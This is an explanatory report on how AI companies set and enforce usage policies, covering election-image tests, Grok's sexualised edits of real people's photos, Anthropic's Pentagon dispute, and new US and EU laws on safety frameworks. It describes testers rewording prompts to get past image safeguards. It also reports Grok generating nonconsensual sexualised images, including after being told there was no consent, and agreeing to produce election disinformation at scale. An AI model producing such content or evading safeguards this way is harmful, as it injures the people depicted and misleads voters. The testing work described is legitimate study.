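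Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number of appeals. The low rate may mean that Anthropic rarely bans the wrong people, or that its reviewers often uphold mistaken bans. It also leaves out anyone who was wrongly banned and didn't appeal. An independent reviewer could estimate how often bans are mistaken by examining a random sample, but would need access to users' conversations.

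Developers publish some of the misuse they find. Since 2024, OpenAI has issued reports on people it has banned, including hackers linked to governments. These reports help other companies that may face the same attackers. But OpenAI chooses which cases to include, and it cannot report misuse it never noticed.

The most specific figures concern child abuse. OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic reported 5,005 in the second half of 2025. The companies have different numbers of users and may search differently, so the gap does not show that OpenAI has a worse problem. Anthropic finds some of this material by comparing uploads with signatures of known images, much as Facebook did with PhotoDNA.

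The EU's Digital Services Act also makes some of this reporting compulsory. It requires OpenAI to publish regular reports on how it moderates content in the EU, and Anthropic has published an *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for its services that the act covers.

### How much the companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, covered ten leading developers. All ten published their lists of prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and two gave users any justification when they did so, according to a post Klyman published before his study. In the next edition, in May 2024, ten of 14 developers disclosed some details of enforcement, and eight said whether users could appeal. Google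 disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on generative AI.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 41 out of 100. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, made several stricter, and included some secretive companies for the first time. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

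Five of the 100 questions in 2025 dealt with usage policies. Two covered who could use a company's models and for what, and all 13 companies disclosed both. The other three covered how the company enforced its policy, how often, and whether its rules differed between regions. Anthropic answered all three, OpenAI one and Meta none.

OpenAI disclosed less about its enforcement methods in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it described how reviewers and classifiers worked together, and how a user who repeatedly broke the rules might be warned, suspended or banned. Wan and colleagues found that the equivalent document for its o3 model in 2025 gave much less detail, and they quote a line saying that the model could refuse to create an image. The 2025 index dropped its earlier questions about justifications and appeals, so it can't show whether companies have improved on either.

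### OpenAI's rule on political campaigning

OpenAI's rule on elections shows how these steps worked up to 2024. In March 2023 the company prohibited customers from using its models to generate "high volumes" of campaign material, or campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. That August, at the Washington Post's request, ChatGPT wrote a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and made a case for Joe Biden to city dwellers in their twenties.

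The requests named a candidate and a demographic group, so they were among the easiest violations to recognise. OpenAI told the Post that it was working on technical safeguards but did not want to block legitimate material, such as a campaign to prevent disease. The ban on high volumes was even harder to build into a model, because a single request does not indicate how many more the user will make.

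In January 2024 OpenAI added a rule against customers building chatbots that pretended to be real candidates. Later that month it suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group of his supporters. This violation was easy to find because anyone could try the chatbot. A campaign that privately used ChatGPT to write targeted emails would leave no such evidence for outsiders.

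*Fake Image Factories* (2024), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested the rules on images with 40 prompts about that year's American election, half about candidates and half about voting. Researchers tried each prompt on four image generators, first as a plain request, such as one for a photo of Biden ill in hospital, and then reworded to get around the tool's safeguards, for example by describing a candidate without naming him. They counted a test as a failure if either version produced an image that at least two of three researchers considered realistic and misleading. The tools failed in 41% of the 160 tests.

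| Image generator | Candidates | Voting | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |

ChatGPT blocked every image of a candidate, and it produced no realistic images until the researchers reworded their prompts. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but it scored fairly low, mainly because its images often had obvious errors.

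The Center for Countering Digital Hate accused the companies of failing to enforce their policies on the voting images, but also wrote that these images did not appear to violate those policies. OpenAI's rule, as the group quoted it, covered "politicians, ballot-boxes, protests" and other content that could influence politics, so a fake photo of ballots in a dumpster probably did break it. OpenAI seems to have enforced the part about politicians much better than the part about ballot boxes, perhaps because a filter can search for a candidate's name.

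After the election OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris and their running mates in the month before the vote. This fits the test result for candidates, but OpenAI did not say how many such requests succeeded. The refusal rate would be 96% if users had made 260,000 requests in total, but 25% if they had made a million. One person trying ten wordings could also account for ten refusals, as with the ads that Facebook rejected before the 2020 election. The figure covered only images of named politicians, the category in which ChatGPT had already done well, and did not include fake photos of ballots or the targeted messages that the Post had obtained in 2023.

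### Other companies' products and open weights

A developer has the most control when people use its model through its own website or app, but many customers reach models through another company, such as a cloud provider, which has its own usage policy. When Klyman wrote, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60% of his 127 categories. To enforce them all, Amazon would have needed separate filters for each policy, or one combined policy as strict as the strictest on every point. Klyman found little evidence that companies offering other developers' models had built the tools to enforce those developers' policies.

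The developer may also know little about what these customers do. IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies in the 2025 index, disclosed that they lacked information about how other companies used their models. Large customers can negotiate private contracts that allow what the public policy forbids, so readers of the policy may not know that one customer has permission to use a model for weapons work. A customer who loses access can often switch to a competitor, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign did with its chatbot.

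Developers lose most of their means of enforcement when they release a model's weights. Users can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see their requests, check the answers or suspend an account. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but a user with modest technical skill can undo this with further training. The developer could sue someone who broke the licence, but Klyman notes that these are copyright licences and that courts may decide copyright doesn't cover model weights.

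The 12 open-weight developers in Klyman's study nonetheless had more restrictions in their policies on average than the other 18 (24.5 compared with 20). He suggests this may be partly because a developer loses little by banning a use if it cannot enforce the ban. The licences do little to stop criminals, but they probably still influence large companies, whose lawyers will want to avoid a breach, and people who had no wish to misuse the model anyway.

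A developer can instead limit what an open-weight model can do by filtering prohibited material out of the training data before release. Klyman found that developers often do this, and cites OpenAI's reduction of erotic content in the training data for GPT-4. OpenAI kept that model on its own servers. Filtering matters more for an open-weight model, because every downloaded copy has the same gap in its training, whether or not the user has read the licence. But users may be able to fill the gap by training the model further on their own material.

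## 2025 and 2026: AI usage policies under test

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers had to apply their usage policies to an American election, to a wave of sexualised images on X, and to the Pentagon, a customer that could punish a developer for turning it down.

### Election rules for the 2026 midterms

OpenAI began showing ads in some of its consumer products in 2026 but refused political ones. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also bans "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns could still use ChatGPT for work that a person directed, such as internal briefings, planning, translation and compliance paperwork.

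OpenAI can enforce the ban on ads more easily than the ban on scaled messaging, because it sells the ad space and can turn advertisers away. Scaled messaging, like the "high volumes" of campaign material that OpenAI banned in 2023, is harder to recognise because the number of requests doesn't show how many voters a message will reach. A volunteer might ask ChatGPT for one letter and email it to 50,000 voters, while a speechwriter might ask for 200 drafts of the same speech. In its election statement, OpenAI did not give a number for scaled messaging or specify whether the ad ban covered issue ads, and it promised the ad ban only for "this cycle".

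OpenAI's formal usage policy was stricter than its election statement. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the policy still banned any use for political campaigning. A campaign manager who used ChatGPT to plan a week of canvassing would have broken the policy as written, although OpenAI said its policies allowed such work. Campaigns therefore had to rely on OpenAI's interpretation of the policy rather than its wording.

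Anthropic, whose models do not make images, video or audio, had a similar set of bans. Before adding its other safeguards, it also tested whether its models would help with legitimate and illegitimate election work, including running a campaign autonomously. Google published election rules for search, advertising and YouTube, but did not describe any for what people could make with Gemini or its image and video generators. Meta likewise explained how it would label AI material on Facebook and Instagram, but not what safeguards applied to its own chatbot, Meta AI. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok.

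In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to the companies recommending measures against deceptive election material, while conservatives accused AI companies of building models biased against them. In their tests for bias, OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusing to discuss certain political topics as a fault, so making a model more cautious about elections may also make it look more biased.

The voluntary accord that twenty companies signed before the 2024 elections no longer added much. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent reporting on whether the companies were keeping their promises.

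### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026, Norden and his colleagues tested how popular AI tools handled false claims about elections. They first posed as people who believed that voting machines were rigged or that noncitizens were voting in large numbers, and put these claims to six chatbots. All six rejected every claim, even when the researchers kept pressing. Norden had expected them to give in, because other studies had found that chatbots tend to agree with users.

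The chatbots were less reliable on details. Half of their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example from Claude, which correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, which was not the developers' fault.

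The results for images were much worse. All six image generators in the study produced convincing fakes, including images of a person stuffing a drop box with mail ballots and of a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. These six tools were not the same set as the six chatbots, which included Claude. One version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake government memo that another version produced. Most of the chatbots could not recognise the fakes as AI-made, even when they had generated the images, and detection remained poor after a California law required companies to offer detection tools.

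Most chatbots refused to help produce such material in bulk. Grok agreed to help and said that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. xAI had apparently never written a rule against it, while the other companies had rules that their tools sometimes failed to follow.

The researchers repeated the image tests in October. The title of their article, Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026), fits only two of the six tools. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that one company had clearly improved, two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little. Meta AI now produced a fake draft executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini made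 more realistic images and had dropped its visible watermark, keeping only an invisible one.

OpenAI was the company that improved. ChatGPT now answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic pictures, a change OpenAI announced on 20 October for images that show election interference or might discourage people from voting. A cartoon still lets someone make a joke or a political point, and few people would mistake it for evidence. OpenAI's ban on election interference still applied to cartoons.

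The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published its study in August, and Norden said they had been receptive. OpenAI did not mention the study when it announced the change, but the study may well have contributed to it. If so, outside testing helped improve a company's rule within about two months, shortly before the election on 3 November. The study had no such effect on Google or Meta.

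The Brennan Center tested what the tools would make on request and did not measure how many voters saw the results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, had separately counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, but it did not establish how many involved AI.

### A better score and a worse one for the same company

NewsGuard also tested OpenAI's new image generator that month and got a very different result from the Brennan Center's. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), the generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

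Both results can be right because the prompts covered different subjects. The Brennan Center asked mainly for scenes and documents about voting, such as ballot stuffing, which OpenAI's October change targeted. NewsGuard asked for images about candidates, and OpenAI did not mention such images when it announced the change. If a tool turned every request for a voting scene into a cartoon but made realistic fakes for eight out of ten requests about candidates, it would have a failure rate of zero in a test of voting scenes alone and 80% in a test of candidates alone.

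The model and the date may also have affected the results. NewsGuard tested a generator it described as new, and the Brennan Center may have run its October prompts on an older one. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that a user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations can change a chatbot's response, and that companies regularly adjust their safeguards. Running both sets of prompts on the same model on the same day would show how much of the difference came from the prompts.

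Since 2024, OpenAI's weak spot had shifted from images about voting to images of politicians. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test that year, ChatGPT made misleading images about voting but none of candidates. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that OpenAI had announced in January 2024 that its image generator would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. In March 2025 OpenAI began allowing images of adult public figures, subject to other limits. A blanket refusal is simple to enforce but blocks harmless satire. After the change, OpenAI's safeguards had to distinguish a harmless picture of a candidate from a damaging lie, and NewsGuard's evidence suggests they usually failed.

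### What OpenAI caught

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, a report on two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that had used ChatGPT.

The Russian campaign ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the organisation hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Those updates helped investigators attribute activity that nobody had previously connected to Russia.

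The Iranian operatives invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to edit and pitch their articles. Real news outlets published nearly 100 of these articles, as reported in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns. This is better evidence of enforcement than its earlier count of 250,000 refused image requests, because the report describes specific operations that journalists and other companies can investigate. An outside tester who submits prompts would be unlikely to find such campaigns, since each request to edit an article looks harmless.

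But the nearly 100 articles had appeared before OpenAI announced the bans. Much of the fake research centre's output was also genuine work by its unwitting staff, who could carry on without ChatGPT. Google runs a comparable investigations team, but Bernard noted in June that its recent bulletin on influence operations did not mention any that had used Google's own AI tools. Perhaps there were few such operations, or Google was not finding or reporting them.

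### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly, often in reply to the original photographs.

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". The ban on sexualising children covered the worst of the images. The second ban was less clear, because xAI could have argued that a picture of an adult in a bikini was not pornographic, however humiliating it was for a woman who had never posed for it. Facebook's first deepfake rule had a similar weakness.

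xAI was unusually well placed to enforce its policy. It had owned X since March 2025, so the same company controlled the model, the accounts of the people making the requests, and the site where the pictures appeared. It did not have to persuade another platform to act or read another developer's provenance data. Yet its main restrictions came only after several governments had intervened.

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
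|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to act, and French ministers reported the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said it had made urgent contact with X |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limited Grok's image-making in replies to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok |
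| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened formal proceedings |

The restriction of 9 January deterred casual users and gave X payment details for anyone who kept using the feature. It also made the feature a paid service, and a spokesman for the British prime minister called the restriction insulting to victims. People without a subscription could still make images through Grok's separate app and website.

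The 14 January rule was much broader. It applied to paying subscribers too, and it named revealing clothing such as bikinis, so X no longer had to decide whether a picture was pornographic. X seems unlikely to have adopted it so quickly without the investigations and blocks, though there was also a public outcry, and advertisers may have complained privately.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not examine the original requests, so the total includes an unknown number of images of invented people or people who had consented. Even if only a tenth of the images showed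 real people without their consent, there would be about 300,000 of them.

After X announced the broader rule, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%), often after the reporters had told it that the person pictured did not consent. In a second round in late January, it produced them for 29 of 43 requests (67%). Rival chatbots refused similar requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was posting far fewer such images than before. X had therefore dealt with the most visible part of the problem, but people could still make the images in private.

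A private picture can do less immediate damage than one posted under the victim's own photograph, but its maker can still send it to her employer or classmates. Outsiders will also find private pictures much harder to count. The estimate of three million was possible only because Grok posted its output publicly.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Election fakes and sexualised images raised the question of whether developers would enforce their rules strictly enough. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected as a customer that the company was too strict.

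In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had already relaxed parts of its public usage policy for some government customers, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence. It still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

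In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic would not drop its limits, and Hegseth gave it until 27 February to change its mind. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic comply. It also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security.

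When the deadline arrived, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on them. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice in early March was narrower. Anthropic said it restricted only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts, so a company that made fighter jet parts could still use Claude in its accounts department.

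Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two statutes with different routes for appeal. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it heard the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during an armed conflict. As of April 2026, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, and neither court had issued a final ruling.

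The break with the government was only partial. Bernard wrote in June that people still saw Anthropic as in conflict with the administration, but that the company had given some partners inside the government access to its Claude Mythos Preview model.

### What rival developers accepted

xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the deadline. It also accepted "all lawful purposes", but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud service, with its own safeguards and staff, rather than install them on military equipment such as drones.

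OpenAI's position differed from Anthropic's mostly in who would interpret the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if a use was legal. OpenAI's first published wording tied its limits closely to existing laws and Pentagon policies, and critics pointed out that the government could change these or interpret them generously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause stating that the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

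OpenAI obtained these terms partly because Anthropic had drawn public attention to the subject. Employees at OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting the same two limits, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Public pressure strengthened OpenAI's contract, just as journalists had repeatedly pushed Facebook to tighten its rules. But the Pentagon and all its other suppliers could also see that Anthropic had lost a major customer by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

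### Who may set such limits?

The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a private company having the final say. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not Anthropic's executives. Someone also has to interpret a company's limits, sometimes urgently. If a missile-defence system has seconds to fire, an officer cannot wait for a supplier to decide whether it counts as fully autonomous. And if every supplier attached its own conditions, the military would face the same problem Amazon has with the usage policies of the developers on its cloud service, but with much more at stake.

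Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved, a technical question that a developer is well qualified to judge. Anthropic did not claim a right to make military decisions. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Each purchase may be lawful, but a model could combine the records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life at very little cost. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this too, unless a court or Congress intervened.

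The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else but a much weaker reason to punish a supplier for refusing, particularly since the Pentagon had signed a contract with these limits in 2025. Judge Lin made the same distinction, observing that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command. Facebook and Google could also turn away political advertisers without anyone questioning their right to, although Facebook had far more control over what voters saw than Anthropic had over the military.

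But Anthropic's refusal protected the public only weakly. It bound the government only while it used Claude, and the Pentagon already had other suppliers, including one that accepted any lawful use. A later Anthropic chief executive could also drop the limits, as Musk dropped Twitter's ban on political ads. Congress could write both limits into law, which would apply them to any model the military bought.

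## 2024 to 2026: laws that bind AI developers

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on the developers of the most capable AI models, but Congress had not. These laws deal mainly with safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer explains how it tests for and limits severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

A usage policy restricts customers, while a safety framework states what the developer itself promises to do. The framework lists the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, the safeguards each ability requires, and the people who decide whether to release a model. Customers who break a usage policy can lose their accounts, but a developer that broke its own framework used to risk little more than criticism. The two documents overlap in places. For example, a classifier that blocks questions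 about nerve agents enforces the usage policy and may also be one of the framework's safeguards.

### How Anthropic rewrote its framework

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones.

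The policy required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights at each higher level of model ability, and Anthropic would pause development if it could not build that protection in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

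Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if it stopped alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, but this is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

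In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The policy requires an outside review only if a report both omits important information and covers a model that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one.

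Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. The old commitment had been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of ability without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. They also warned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without disclosing more.

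Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Some of these revisions strengthened the policy. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

### California makes frameworks compulsory

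California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

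A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law concerns only "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

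Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or alert the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see only an annual summary that doesn't name the companies.

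The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about its compliance. A frontier developer with less revenue must still report incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

Outsiders would struggle to discover most violations, so the law protects safety staff who report them. It bars developers from retaliating and requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports.

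The California legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, when the drafters expected there to be enough qualified auditors. The final law does not require audits. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

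### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). SB 53 has no such limit on the models themselves. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

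Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, dropped the ban on releasing risky models and copied most of California's law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the main differences from California's law are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office that can write further rules. Large developers must also register with the office and disclose their major owners.

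Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law's annual audits have no equivalent in the other two states. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
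| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

A $1 million fine would take at most 0.2% of a year's revenue from even the smallest company in the "large" category. The fines may matter less than the publicity or the prospect of the attorney general proving in court that a company lied about safety.

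Illinois's audits could make violations easier to find. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

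These are better terms than Guidehouse had when it checked Meta's housing ads using totals that Meta supplied. But a developer can restrict the auditors' note-taking and make them read sensitive documents on its premises. The auditors also check whether the company has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is any good.

### The company still writes the rules

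All three states leave the content of the framework largely to the developer. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, but does not set those thresholds. One company could require extra safeguards once a model can help a biology student make a known pathogen. Another could wait until a model can help experts design a new one. Both would comply if they published their thresholds and followed them.

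This is co-regulation, and it gives a company a reason to promise less, since a demanding framework is easier to break than a vague one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would meet its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The company also praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments.

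About two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It did so openly and gave its reasons, and the law would have required no more even if the commitment had been in the company's compliance framework. SB 53 can hold a company to a promise in its framework only until the company withdraws it. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not those statements appear in the framework.

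### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure their models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

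These duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, but its proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

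A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of systemic-risk models are expected to write a safety and security framework and reports on individual models. The chapter is the main basis for *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both still have to comply with the Act.

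The EU has gone further than the American states by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as publish a plan for them. Companies still draft the plans, but the Commission can judge a plan inadequate.

### Do these laws reach usage policies?

The American laws regulate usage policies only slightly. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use when they release it. New York and Illinois have the same requirement. The EU AI Act requires developers to include their acceptable use policies in the documentation they keep for regulators and give to companies that build on their models.

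None of these provisions requires a developer to ban a particular use or to publish how often it enforces a ban. The state laws mostly require disclosures that companies already made voluntarily, as the 2025 transparency index showed. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), New York's new office may add reporting requirements, but only if they serve the purpose of the RAISE Act, which is mainly about catastrophic risk.

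SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the misuse that usage policies cover. It does not cover Grok's sexualised images or the fake photographs of ballot stuffing, though these caused or could have caused serious harm. State laws on election deepfakes mostly target the people who distribute them. SB 53 also exempts lawful activity by the federal government and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it would not have helped Anthropic keep its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models.

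California's SB 53 does not require developers to enforce their usage policies, but a policy can become enforceable indirectly if a developer's safety framework relies on it. For example, a framework might promise that the developer will detect and ban customers who seek help with biological weapons. If the developer stopped looking for those customers, California could fine it for breaking its framework.

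### Can a company be sued for breaking its own policy?

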